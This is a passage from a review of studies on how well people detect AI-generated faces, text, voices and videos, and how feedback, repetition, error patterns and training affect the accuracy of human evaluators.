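Many studies let people take as long as they like and record how long they took, but the results are hard to interpret. Difficult items take longer and produce more errors, as Ratcliff's model predicts, but careful people also take longer over everything, which links long viewing times to correct answers. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), slower answers were more accurate, perhaps because the slower participants were trying harder. A correlation near zero, like the one for replays, could mean that time has no effect or that the two influences cancelled out.

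The answer people give also affects how long they take. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, had people judge 20 portraits each and modelled their response times. People answered faster on AI portraits than on real ones when they were right, and more slowly when they were wrong. Both results follow if people are quicker to say "AI" than "real". Someone who finds a flaw can stop looking, while someone who finds nothing tends to check a little longer. A long viewing time may therefore mean that the person found nothing, and whether it is associated with accuracy will depend on how many of the portraits are real.

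Random assignment removes these problems. When a website randomly gives visitors one second or 20 to view an image, hard images and careful visitors are equally common in both conditions, so any difference in accuracy must come from the time limit. However, people who know they have one second may concentrate harder than people who know they have 20, which would make the measured benefit of looking longer too small.

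### What people can do at a glance

Ivory and colleagues showed faces for 2.75 seconds and played each voice once, and their participants still beat chance on both. They suggest that longer exposure may not improve detection much and that people may rely mainly on rapid perception, but they had no group with longer exposure to test this. Comparing their results with those of studies that allowed unlimited viewing cannot isolate the effect of time either, because those studies used different faces. Visitors to Kamali and colleagues' website also beat chance comfortably with one second, yet they gained 10 points on generated images when they had more time.

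A conference abstract, *Detect AI-generated faces in a glance?*, reports an experiment in which the researchers set the viewing times, from 17 milliseconds to one second. The benefit of longer viewing depended on how the faces were made. Participants recognised more than 83% of the faces from Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, even at 17 milliseconds. They recognised only about 20% of face swaps, in which software puts one person's face on another's head, but did better on these with more time. Their accuracy on StyleGAN faces was only around 7%, and longer viewing did not help.

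Participants were right about only 7% of the StyleGAN faces, meaning they called 93% of them real. They also called more than 83% of the real faces real, so the fakes must have looked about as real to them as the photographs did, which would explain why extra time made no difference. But one second is short, and a slower search might reveal flaws in StyleGAN faces that people miss at a glance.

### Newer generators

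The images on Kamali and colleagues' website came from models available in 2024, and the researchers expected visible errors to change as models improved. Most studies of newer generators have fixed the viewing or listening time or left it to participants, so they cannot show how extra time affects people's judgments of current output. In *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026), participants watched real videos and versions made with Google's Veo 3.1, all five seconds long. The 87 participants in *Synthetic Realities* (2026) could replay each of 36 videos as often as they wanted. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), Müller and Choong also let listeners replay clips from 138 speech systems as often as they wanted. For *MIRROR* (2026), researchers recorded how long 50 people spent on images from 27 generators but did not assign the times.

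Newer images are not always harder to recognise. Kim and Kim's participants judged portraits from models available in July 2025 and were right 85% of the time, compared with 73% for generated portraits on Kamali and colleagues' website, although the website's images had been selected much more strictly. Accuracy also varied by generator. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* reanalysed Kim and Kim's data and found accuracy of 80% for portraits from ChatGPT-4o and 89% for those from Google's Imagen 3, a gap almost as large as the gain from 19 extra seconds of viewing on the 2024 images.

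Better generators could make viewing time more or less important. If they first remove flaws that people notice at a glance, such as waxy skin, a larger share of the flaws people still catch will be ones that take slow inspection to find. If they also get the rackets and guitar strings right, extra time will help as little as it did with the StyleGAN faces. Video experiments would also have to vary clip length and the number of viewings separately, because only a longer clip gives people new material to judge.

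## Experiments on repeated judging, with and without feedback

Paid evaluators often judge hundreds of outputs in a row, and they might improve with practice. To separate the effect of practice from that of feedback, researchers have to compare people who get feedback with people who don't.

### A randomised comparison

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) compared judging with and without immediate feedback among 254 native speakers of Czech. They gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of texts from many genres and asked it to continue each in the same style. Participants saw about 100 words of the AI continuation beside about 100 words of the real one. They said which passage read more easily, which one a person had written, and how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 7. Each participant judged 17 pairs drawn at random from 672, plus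 three attention checks. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to see the correct labels after every pair, while the others saw their results only at the end.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.1% | 55.4% |
| d′, from the formula for pairs | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Odds of a correct answer, per further trial | up 5% | down 1% (not significant) |
| Odds of a correct answer, per extra point of confidence | up 9% (not significant) | down 13% |
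| Odds of a correct answer when the human text seemed easier to read | 3.4 times as high | 7.9 times as high |

Participants chose between two texts, so the feedback group can't have done better by correcting a bias, such as the early tendency to say "fake" that Kamali and colleagues saw on their website.

The odds in the table are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A rise of 5% per trial more than doubles the odds over the session. With average accuracy at 65%, accuracy would climb from roughly 55% on the first pair to 74% on the last. Actual accuracy fluctuated much more, and Milička and colleagues warn that a steep rise after the first trial may be noise. But the feedback group was consistently ahead in the second half of the session.

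The trend without feedback was not significant, and any real improvement the experiment missed was probably small. At the most favourable end of the confidence interval, these participants would have gained only about four percentage points over the whole session. The difference between the two groups' trends is nearly four times its standard error. Participants therefore learned little or nothing about this task from seventeen judgments without feedback. The experiment was too short to show whether they would learn more from several hundred.

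### Confident mistakes

The two groups were about equally confident on average, at 4.2 with feedback and 4.3 without. But participants without feedback made the most errors when they felt most certain. When they chose 7 on the confidence scale, they were right less than half the time. Both groups also answered faster when they felt confident, so evaluators who get no feedback may spend the least time on the judgments that most need checking. Feedback largely removed the problem of confident errors. Participants who received it tended to be more accurate when they were confident, but this tendency was not statistically significant.

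Milička and colleagues think that participants arrived with false beliefs about how AI writes, and that feedback dispelled them. One was that the more readable passage must be the human one. Participants found the AI passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs, so anyone who always followed this rule would have been right only about 30% of the time. Participants also seem to have expected AI text to be formal, static and tightly connected, like an administrative document. This expectation helped them when the AI passage fit the description but misled them when the human passage did.

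Several participants without feedback were consistently wrong, presumably because they stuck to a bad rule. Nobody in the feedback group showed that pattern. Someone with such a rule reads the evidence backwards, and judging more items without feedback only repeats the mistake. A few corrections may be enough to make them drop or reverse the rule, which would explain how accuracy could rise within 17 trials.

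Other results fit this explanation. Readability still affected the feedback group's accuracy, but much less. Differences in style between the two passages predicted accuracy on four of eight measures without feedback, but on only one with it. That one result was barely significant and, among eight measures, could easily be chance. Before the task, participants also rated their agreement that AI writes grammatically correct text, which GPT-4o largely did. Without feedback, each extra point of agreement on a seven-point scale raised the odds of a correct answer by 26%. With feedback, this belief made no detectable difference. The belief was one of nine attitudes the researchers asked about, and they advise caution in interpreting the result.

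Feedback may also have kept people trying. The researchers excluded 33 of their 291 recruits for failing attention checks, so boredom was a problem, and seeing a result after every pair makes a dull task more like a game. But extra effort alone would not lead people to rely less on readability. Participants also learned from the output of only one model given one prompt, so part of their new skill may be knowledge of patterns in GPT-4o's output.

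### When feedback was not enough

Players of the game in *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) also learned the right answer after every round, but only some of them improved. They read a passage one sentence at a time. Each passage began with human writing and usually switched to text from a language model, in most cases a version of GPT-2, which is far weaker than current models. Players tried to stop at the first machine-written sentence. They earned five points for stopping there, one point less for each sentence they were late, and nothing for stopping too early.

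The players were students in two sections of an artificial intelligence course at the University of Pennsylvania. Group A received basic instructions and a fixed amount of course credit for 30 minutes of play. Group B received a detailed guide to spotting machine-written text and credit that rose with their score. Group A did not improve with more rounds (correlation −0.06), while Group B did (0.42).

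Dugan and colleagues conclude that people can improve given proper incentives, but the groups differed in more than incentives. Group B also had the guide, and its members played an average of 148 rounds, compared with 46 in Group A. Any of these differences, or all of them together, could have produced the improvement. Trials of training are needed to measure how much the taught cues contributed.

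Group B may also have learned how to score points rather than how to detect machine text. Late guesses earned more points on average than early ones, and some players who noticed this began to give the same late answer every round, which also let them avoid stating a reason. Dugan and colleagues deleted every run of five or more identical answers, which removed 3,694 answers from 61 of the 241 players. A player who gradually shifted towards later guesses would have passed this filter and still scored more.

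Group A's failure to improve is harder to explain away, since Milička and colleagues' participants improved in 17 trials without any reward for accuracy. The kind of feedback may partly explain this. A reader who sees two labelled passages side by side can check at once whether the easier one was human, whereas a player who stopped two sentences late learns where the switch came but not which of many possible clues should have revealed it. Students who got the same credit whatever they scored also had little reason to work this out. Players became faster over time, and they tended to score higher on rounds where they spent longer, so haste may have cancelled out some learning.

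Repeat players improved little in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, in which 165 people completed 233 sessions of 20 images each. Accuracy was 53.3% on first sessions and 53.8% over all sessions, which implies about 55% on the 68 repeat sessions. The margin of error on that last figure is more than three points either way, so the data are consistent with either no improvement or a modest one. The AI images were the most convincing of several attempts at each picture, which left players few clues to learn from. The published description of the game omits whether players saw the right answers, so the result isn't evidence for or against feedback.

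### Fast gains, then a plateau

The clearest learning curve comes from an online game described in *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Pizzi and Williams, 2021). In 14,912 rounds, 472 people judged whether voice clips were authentic or fake. After each answer, the game showed the correct label and an AI detector's verdict. Among people who played at least 20 rounds, accuracy rose from 67% in the first ten to 80%, then stayed there despite continued feedback. The same people played both the first and second ten rounds, so the rise can't come from weaker players giving up.

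Müller and Choong later ran the same game with newer synthetic voices and found a smaller gain. Accuracy was 67.0% in the first five rounds and 71.0% among people who had played more than 15, and it levelled off after about 20. The two figures don't cover the same group of people, and only 136 of the 1,768 players reached round 50. If poor listeners tended to leave early, some of the four-point gain came from their leaving rather than from learning.

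One likely reason for the smaller gain is that the later game used many more speech systems, 138 compared with 13 in the original. Players of the original game heard each system often enough to get to know it. The newer systems were also generally better, and the two games differ in too many ways to separate these causes.

Neither game had a group without feedback, so neither can show that feedback caused the rise. But the shape of the curve fits Milička and colleagues' account. If players were mainly dropping a few wrong assumptions, or learning how often to answer "fake", they would improve quickly and then stop. A skill that depended on hearing ever finer differences would probably keep improving for longer. How often players learn to answer "fake" also depends on the share of fake items, which was about half in both games.

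Feedback reinforces any clue that works in the examples being judged, including accidental ones. In the recordings that Müller and colleagues used, the length of the silence in a clip was strongly related to whether the clip was fake. An AI detector that could use this clue reached 95% accuracy, but it did about as well as people once the silence was removed. Nobody knows whether any players also used the silence, but an evaluator who learned such a clue would improve in the game and lose the advantage outside it.

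The two games also give a rough idea of the effect of exposure outside the laboratory, where people hear synthetic voices but seldom learn which ones they were. Between the earlier game and the later one, accuracy on fake clips hardly changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, while accuracy on real clips fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that listeners had become more sceptical of all speech, not worse at hearing fakes. In signal detection terms, however, these figures correspond to a fall in d′ from about 1.21 to 0.92 and a slight shift towards answering "fake". Listeners had become worse at telling real from fake, and caught about as many fakes as before only by doubting more real voices. The obvious explanation is that synthetic speech had improved, and whatever listeners had learned from years of exposure did not make up for it.

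### When repetition makes a false claim more believable

Repetition can also make people's judgments worse. In 1977, Hasher and colleagues had college students rate the truth of 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart, with some statements appearing every time. Students gave the repeated statements higher ratings, whether they were true or false, as Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) recount in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that people process a familiar statement more easily and take that ease as a sign of truth. Milička and colleagues' participants similarly mistook ease of reading for a sign of human authorship.

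Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. The effect did not differ significantly between true and false statements, or between exact repetition and rewording. According to Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, it appears even when a statement contradicts what people already know, and after delays of up to a month.

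The result for rewording matters for AI output because a chatbot that repeats a false claim will usually word it differently each time. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested AI-written repetition by having ChatGPT paraphrase false posts from two American disinformation campaigns, one about the 2020 election and one about COVID-19. Their 1,200 participants saw identical copies of a campaign message, AI paraphrases of it, or control posts. In the two repetition conditions, seven of every ten posts carried the message.

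Neither identical copies nor paraphrases significantly raised belief in the false claims. The result closest to significance was for identical copies, which raised belief in a related claim by 0.13 points on a six-point scale, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.26 (p = 0.051). Paraphrases raised belief in the exact claim by about as much, with a wider interval of −0.02 to 0.29. Participants who saw the paraphrases did think that more people agreed with the campaign's broad claim, but the increase was not significantly larger than for identical copies. In an unplanned analysis, paraphrases raised belief more among Republicans than among Democrats. That result was barely significant (p = 0.046), and with so many comparisons it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

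Dash and colleagues give two reasons why they may have missed a real effect of repetition. Participants already disbelieved the claims, rating them about 2.5 out of six on average, and repetition raises belief most when people don't know whether a statement is true. Participants also rated repeated and new material in separate blocks, whereas the effect seems to depend on repeated statements feeling easier to process than the new ones around them. An evaluator checking unfamiliar facts in a mixed batch of answers works in conditions closer to those in which repetition raises belief.

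### Why an evaluator's task matters

Judging a statement's truth at the first encounter offers some protection against the illusory-truth effect. In the studies where participants did this, Ye and colleagues found an effect of only 0.10, not clearly different from zero, compared with 0.42 when participants first did an unrelated task with the statements. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found the same pattern with claims about invented brands. In their first experiment, 527 people simply read 60 claims and later rated them as truer than 60 new ones. Whether a claim had been labelled "advertising" or "study" made no significant difference. In the second experiment, participants judged each claim's truth when they first saw it, and later rated old and new claims as equally true.

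Evaluators who check facts from the start should therefore be fairly safe at first, though Ye and colleagues cite evidence that the protection fades after about two days. But evaluators who rate answers for tone or helpfulness read the claims without having to decide whether they are true. If they later have to check facts in the same system's output, its most frequent errors may already sound familiar. Giving them more time for the first reading may not help, since the effect was larger in studies that showed each statement for more than five seconds. However, this difference did not hold in every check that Ye and colleagues ran.

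Telling people that a claim is false works much better. Participants who got this feedback later rated the repeated claims as *less* true than new ones, by about one standard deviation, though that estimate rests on only nine results. A general warning that some statements might be false made no significant difference.

Judging 100 different answers therefore differs from seeing one claim 100 times, although both count as more exposure. Different answers give an evaluator new evidence about the system, and with feedback the evaluator can use each one to test a belief about what the system's errors look like. When a system repeats a false claim, the repetition adds no evidence about whether the claim is true. In the formula for correlated looks, ρ is 1 and d′ stays at its value after the first look, but the evaluator can still come to view the claim more favorably with every copy.

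The damage from repetition depends on which claims are repeated. An evaluator with a d′ of 1 and a neutral criterion flags 69% of false claims and 31% of true ones. Suppose that repetition makes a claim seem truer by 0.4 standard deviations (an invented figure). If true and false claims are repeated equally often, the evaluator flags 54% of the false ones and 18% of the true ones, becoming more trusting with no change in sensitivity. But if a system keeps making the same error while its correct statements vary, only the error comes to seem truer. The evaluator then still flags 31% of true claims but only 54% of false ones, and d′ falls from 1 to 0.6.

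## Experiments on learning one system's errors from many of its outputs

An evaluator who reads a hundred different answers from a system can learn things that no single answer shows, such as which questions the system tends to get wrong or how often it repeats itself. This requires comparing outputs, and the simplest comparison is between two of them.

### What a pair shows and what it hides

In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* (Chein, Martinez and Barone, 2024), 187 people judged 96 short news texts one at a time, half of them written by ChatGPT. After some of the texts they also saw two social media comments side by side and picked the one a person had written. They judged 57% of the texts correctly and picked the human comment in 78% of the pairs. Choosing between two items is easier than judging one, but not by enough to explain this difference, because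 the participants' average d′ of 0.40 on single texts predicts only 61% correct for pairs.

The other 17 points could come from the comparison or from the comments themselves, since ChatGPT's casual comments may be easier to recognise than its headlines. Chein and colleagues knew of no study that had tested the same material both ways. Mai and colleagues' experiment with voices is better evidence, because listeners heard the same kind of recordings singly or in pairs, and accuracy with pairs was still higher than predicted.

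Research on deepfakes, videos in which software has altered or replaced a person's face, has had similar results. *Are humans better than AI at detecting deepfakes*, an article in Input, reports that 82% of 882 people outperformed the leading detection model when they saw a real and a fake video side by side. When people judged single videos, only between 13% and 37% did. Because these figures compare people with a model, they can't show how much of the advantage came from the easier format. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), which describes the same experiment, reports that the researchers found no evidence that accuracy rose as people watched more pairs.

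In all these studies, one item in each pair was genuine. Evaluators of AI output often compare two answers from the same system instead, and a fault that both answers share does not distinguish them. If both flatter the user, the evaluator can pick the better-written one without noticing the flattery.

A pair of outputs is also too small a sample to show how often something recurs. If a system has 100,000 equally likely outputs, two drawn at random will match on average once in 100,000 tries, so an evaluator needs a larger batch to tell whether the system repeats itself.

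### Searching a batch for duplicates

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, worked out how large that batch has to be. They studied generative adversarial networks, the leading image generators of the time, in which one network makes images while a second tries to tell them from real ones. Such a generator could produce convincing faces but only a small number of different ones, a fault called mode collapse. People could not detect this from a single face, nor could they look through hundreds of thousands of faces to count the different ones.

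Their test rests on the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, although there are 366 possible dates, because 23 people form 253 pairs. In general, a batch of s outputs contains s(s − 1)/2 pairs. If the system has N equally likely outputs, then

chance of at least one duplicate ≈ 1 − exp(−s²/2N)

The chance that a batch of s outputs contains a duplicate reaches one half when the number of distinct outputs, N, is about 0.72s². Arora and Zhang round this up to s², estimating that a system has roughly s² distinct outputs if about half of all batches of size s contain a duplicate.

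About half of the batches of 400 faces from DCGAN, a generator trained on pictures of celebrities, contained a duplicate. The rule gives 400², or 160,000 distinct faces, and the more exact formula gives about 115,000. In batches of 640, the chance of a duplicate was 90%, which implies about 89,000. These estimates agree fairly well, and all are below the roughly 200,000 pictures in the training set. The training pictures closest to the duplicated faces showed different faces, so the generator was not simply copying them. Another design, called ALI, needed batches of 1,000, which implies up to a million distinct faces.

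A batch of 400 faces contains 79,800 pairs, and an evaluator who spent one second on each would need 22 hours. In the test, software measures how similar the images are and picks out the 20 closest pairs, and a person decides whether any of them are duplicates. The software can be crude, because any duplicate it overlooks only makes the repertoire seem larger than it is. But the person has to be able to recognise a duplicate. When Arora and Zhang tried the test on an older type of generator, the faces were too blurry to tell whether two were the same.

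The estimate can also be wrong if some outputs are much more common than others. Arora and Zhang's example is a generator that produces one image 10% of the time and otherwise never repeats itself. A batch of 20 would contain that image at least twice about 61% of the time, and the s² rule would give an estimated repertoire of only 400 images. They argue that such unevenness is itself a failure.

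That exception may be the more useful case for language models. Suppose a chatbot that is asked for a joke tells the same one 10% of the time. An evaluator who reads one reply to each of many different requests will probably never notice the repetition, while one who reads 20 replies to the same request has a better than even chance of seeing the joke twice. The software would have to compare meanings, because a chatbot can repeat a joke in different words.

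### Errors that are easy to learn

Duplicates are easy to describe once someone has found them, but learning where a system goes wrong is harder because the evaluator has to work out what its errors have in common.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes a game that isolates this kind of learning. Players decide whether box-like objects on an assembly line are defective, with advice from an AI system whose errors follow a rule the experimenter sets. Accepting correct advice earns 4 cents, accepting wrong advice costs 16 cents, and working out the answer without the AI earns nothing. If the advice is right 80% of the time, a player who always accepts it breaks even, while one who has learned exactly when the advice is wrong can make 3.2 cents per object on average. The objects are artificial, so no player starts with expertise, and earnings depend on what players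 learn about the AI.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed experimentally in *Beyond Accuracy* that people's grasp of when an AI system errs depends on more than the system's accuracy. People found it easiest to work with a system whose errors consistently followed a simple rule. The number of features they had to consider also mattered.

Suppose an AI system is always wrong about small red boxes. People can spot this rule after seeing a few of them. If the system is wrong about only half of the small red boxes, every correct answer about one looks like evidence against the rule. Extra features increase the number of rules that could explain the same errors. With three features that each have two values, 18 possible rules mention one or two features. With ten such features, there are 200.

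### Fifty examples of one model's quirks

Real systems also have rules of this kind, though nobody designed them. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) studied a model that answered questions about images, which they nicknamed Vicki. It always gave one of 1,000 possible answers, even when the question made no sense for the image. When asked what people were doing in a picture without people, it named something people might plausibly do there. When asked the colour of the grass in a picture without grass, it tended to name one of the picture's main colours.

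In a first study, 88 participants who knew nothing about Vicki expected it to answer correctly 75% of the time, but it was right only 62% of the time. They were especially confident in its counting, which was one of its weaknesses.

In the main experiment, each participant saw a single question, such as "What time is it?", with 100 different images. Some participants predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. During the first 50 images, the feedback group learned after each prediction what Vicki had done. Nobody got feedback on the last 50, which served as the test.

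| | Without feedback | With feedback | Simple strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether Vicki is right | 62.7% | 75.8% | 58.3% (always say "right") |
| Predicting Vicki's exact answer | 21.3% | 51.1% | 31.4% (always give its usual answer to the question) |

The second row is more impressive because the feedback group did far better than someone who had only memorised Vicki's most common answer. Participants learned, for instance, that Vicki answered "What time is it?" with periods such as "daytime" instead of clock times. They also noticed which kinds of picture led to which answer.

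The paper reports a small sample of 28 participants, although two for every combination of question, task and feedback condition would make 56. The group given feedback saw 50 of Vicki's answers and the other group saw none, so the experiment can't show whether people needed to make predictions and be corrected, or whether reading the 50 answers would have worked as well. Each person was also trained and tested on the same question, so the results provide little evidence of how well people would have predicted Vicki's answers to a new one.

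Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried showing the pattern directly. They trained another 14 people on groups of 4 to 16 images to which Vicki had given the same answer, and asked them to guess that answer. During training, 68.7% of guesses were correct, compared with 49.3% for single images. But on the final test, which used single images, these participants scored only 41.6%, about ten points below those who had trained on single images. The researchers think that looking for what the images had in common drew attention away from the details of each one. Evaluators can see from a group of images that a pattern exists, but to predict the next output they also have to know which features of a single image trigger the answer, and learning that requires seeing cases where the answer changes.

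Information about Vicki's inner workings did not help. Some participants saw how confident it was in its top five answers, and others saw maps of the image regions that had influenced it. Participants who got this information along with feedback did no better than those who got feedback alone. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see false patterns in this information.

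### When people miss the pattern

Feedback helped players of Stall Catchers much less. In this online game, volunteers contribute to Alzheimer's research by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and saying whether the blood is flowing or stalled. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 58 players a simulated assistant that was correct on 75% of the videos. Players judged 40 videos with the assistant's advice and learned the correct answer after each one, then judged 40 more with advice but no feedback.

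The assistant made ten errors in each set of 40, and the researchers randomly assigned players to one of three versions. One version missed nine stalls and raised one false alarm, another did the reverse, and the third made five errors of each kind. Afterwards, 72% of players disagreed or were unsure when asked whether they knew what types of errors the assistant made. Their guesses suggest that this modesty was justified:

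| Assistant's errors in each set | Said "more on stalled" | Said "equal" | Said "more on flowing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 on stalled, 1 on flowing | 4 | 11 | 2 |
| 5 on each | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| 1 on stalled, 9 on flowing | 1 | 10 | 5 |

Players were about as likely to say "equal" when it was false (21 of 33) as when it was true (12 of 19). Of the 12 players who had a lopsided assistant and named a side, nine named the right one. A few may have noticed something, but with so few players the result could be luck.

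Players saw enough errors to detect that the assistant made one kind more often than the other. If an assistant makes both kinds equally often, ten errors will split nine to one or more unevenly only about 2% of the time. A player who had kept count could also have used the result to judge which answers to trust more. In the version that missed stalls, "stalled" answers were right 11 times out of 12, but "flowing" answers were right only 19 times out of 28.

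The players' job was to judge the videos, though, and their feedback was about the videos. To learn about the assistant, they had to remember its advice, compare it with the correct answer and keep separate counts of the two kinds of error. Vicki's observers only had to predict the model, and their feedback was about the model. Vicki also gave the same answer whenever it was given the same question and image, so its mistakes often had a visible cause. The assistant's errors depended on whether the blood was flowing, which players found hard to see, and even among stalled vessels it got some right and others wrong. In Bansal and colleagues' terms, its errors were inconsistent as well as hard to describe.

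Players could still correct individual errors without knowing the pattern. Players whose assistant mostly raised false alarms rejected about two thirds of its wrong advice, while those whose assistant mostly missed stalls rejected about half. Players were already better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones, so they could overrule a false alarm on their own judgment.

Players also rated the assistant's performance higher after the videos without feedback (3.32 on a five-point scale) than after those with feedback (2.45), although its accuracy was the same. Everyone saw the videos with feedback first, so growing familiarity may explain some of the rise. The more likely reason is that players didn't notice many of the assistant's errors once nobody pointed them out.

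People asked to rate a system may judge something other than what they were asked about. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), Romy Müller had people rate a simulated AI that marked people it detected near railway tracks. Each of the 33 participants in the first experiment rated 48 sequences of ten images. An instruction video explained that the system's only task was to find people and that it could not assess danger. Yet across three experiments, the position of people relative to the tracks influenced ratings more than any other factor, including how many images contained mistakes. It is reasonable to care more about a missed person on the tracks, but someone using these ratings to learn when the system misses people would mostly learn where its misses seemed most frightening.

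### Choosing examples to teach from

If people struggle to find a pattern in the outputs they happen to see, a developer who knows the pattern could choose outputs that reveal it. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) automates this choice. The method assumes that a person who learns from one example whether to trust the AI will apply that lesson to similar cases and rely on earlier beliefs for the rest. An algorithm then adds examples one at a time, always picking the one that should prevent the most mistakes.

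They tested the method with 150 paid workers, who answered questions about Wikipedia passages and could let a simulated AI answer instead. The passages fell into 11 topics, such as soccer or music, and the AI was either always right or always wrong about each topic. By Bansal and colleagues' standard, such errors are about as easy to learn as possible.

Fifty workers studied nine examples chosen by the algorithm. For each, they answered the question, saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, looked at two contrasting examples and a list of typical words, and wrote down a lesson. Of the 50, 25 wrote the right lessons, of the form "the AI is good at this topic". Most of the others drew lessons that were too broad, too narrow or about the type of question, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. In a second group, whose examples were chosen by a rival method, 14 of 50 got the lessons right. That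 group saw neither the contrasting examples nor the word lists, so the first group's advantage may come from how the examples were presented rather than which examples were chosen.

On a 15-question test without feedback, the taught workers scored 58.2 out of 100 for how closely their final answers matched the correct ones. A third group, which had no teaching, scored 57.6, but its members could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, and the taught workers couldn't. Teaching seems to have made up for not seeing the answer, though measuring its effect would require a group that had no teaching and couldn't see the answer.

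Workers with accurate lessons scored about nine points higher than taught workers with inaccurate ones. Careful readers probably both learn better lessons and answer more questions correctly, so the lessons may not explain the whole difference. These workers also made surprisingly little use of what they knew. If they had let the AI answer only on topics where they knew it was always right, their score on the questions it answered would have been close to 100, but it was 53. Their own notes were on the screen throughout the test, so forgetting can't explain this. They may have let the AI answer despite the lesson because it took less effort than searching the passage.

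### Telling people where the system fails

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, told people about an AI's failures instead of having them learn the failures from its outputs. The 225 participants spotted fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. In each task, one group worked alone, one had advice from a simulated AI, and one had the same advice plus written warnings about the AI's failures.

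Each participant judged 30 items. The AI was right about 19 of 20 ordinary items but only two of five in one weak category and one of five in another. The warnings appeared only with the ten items in the weak categories and gave the model's accuracy for that type of item, such as 20%. Participants therefore did not have to discover the weak categories or recognise them.

People who had both advice and warnings were about 14 percentage points more accurate than people working alone on reviews and about eight points more accurate on birds, with no significant difference on satellite images. But they did not do significantly better overall in any of the three tasks than people who had the advice without warnings, which is the comparison that tests the warnings.

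The warning helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker. People with unexplained advice did worse on these birds than people working alone, because they accepted the AI's mistakes. The warning removed this harm by telling people which two species the AI confused, and most could tell them apart once they knew to look. On satellite images, people working alone were already right about 90% of the time, so they had little need for a warning.

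The warnings did not improve accuracy on the weak categories of hotel reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants knew the AI was probably wrong but not what to do about it. But the only options were "truthful" and "deceptive", so when the AI is right 20% of the time, choosing the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Participants apparently did not realize this, or were reluctant to act on it without seeing for themselves why a review was fake. An explicit instruction to choose the other answer might have worked better.

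In an unplanned analysis, Cabrera and colleagues also looked at how accuracy changed over the 30 items. On satellite images and birds, people with warnings were more accurate at first than those with advice alone, who needed time to notice how the AI failed. On reviews, both groups began at about the same level. Accuracy then rose significantly among people with warnings, by about 18 points over the session, but showed no significant trend among people with advice alone. The researchers did not report directly testing whether the two trends differed, and with about 25 people per group, the difference may not be reliable.

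Some participants found a pattern without help. One who had only the AI's advice on birds wrote that it was good at the main type of bird but might get the subtype wrong, which was what the two weak categories had in common. Such participants could write the warnings for other users. Cabrera and colleagues suggest collecting such reports from users and letting others vote on them. They also point to software such as Slice Finder, which searches a model's results for groups of cases with unusually large errors. As in the birthday test, the software would narrow the search and a person would judge what it found.

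Written warnings are also easier to replace than habits when a developer updates the system. The new version may fail on cases that the old one handled well, and users who learned the old pattern will then trust the new version in the wrong places. In informal tests, Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that people who had learned to predict one model that answers questions about images could also predict another, so some of this knowledge may carry over between similar systems. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few studies have examined how patterns of errors affect what people learn.

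## Trials of short training courses

The written warnings from Cabrera and colleagues described the failures of one particular model. A training course teaches people, before they start judging, what flaws in AI output tend to look like more generally. An early trial, *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021), tested three quick ways of training evaluators to recognise text written by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Evaluators received detailed instructions, annotated examples, or human and machine passages side by side. Untrained evaluators had done no better than chance. Training raised accuracy to 55% at best, and the improvement was not significant across the three kinds of text.

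More recent trials have mostly asked people to tell AI pictures from photographs, usually of faces. The effect of training ranged from almost no improvement to nearly doubling accuracy. Much of that variation comes from how the researchers measured improvement, what they taught, and which generator made the pictures.

### Five minutes on artifacts

*Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested a course that took about five minutes. Participants looked at six AI faces, each with a caption describing its flaws, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. They then judged ten faces, learned after each one whether they were right, and saw the six examples again. All the AI faces came from StyleGAN3, a generator released in 2021.

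Of the 664 participants, 283 were super-recognisers, who had scored at least two standard deviations above average on three tests of face recognition. In the first experiment, which showed one face at a time, untrained people of ordinary ability flagged 31% of the AI faces and trained people of ordinary ability flagged 51%. Among super-recognisers, the figures were 41% and 64%.

Training brought ordinary observers from below chance only up to chance. Their average d′ rose from −0.49 to −0.07, where a negative value means that they called AI faces real more often than they called real faces real. Super-recognisers improved from chance (0.02) to modestly above it (0.74). In a second experiment, participants tried to pick the AI face from a pair containing one AI face and one real face. Trained super-recognisers were right 64% of the time, up from 54%, while ordinary observers rose from 42%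 to 48%, which is again no better than chance.

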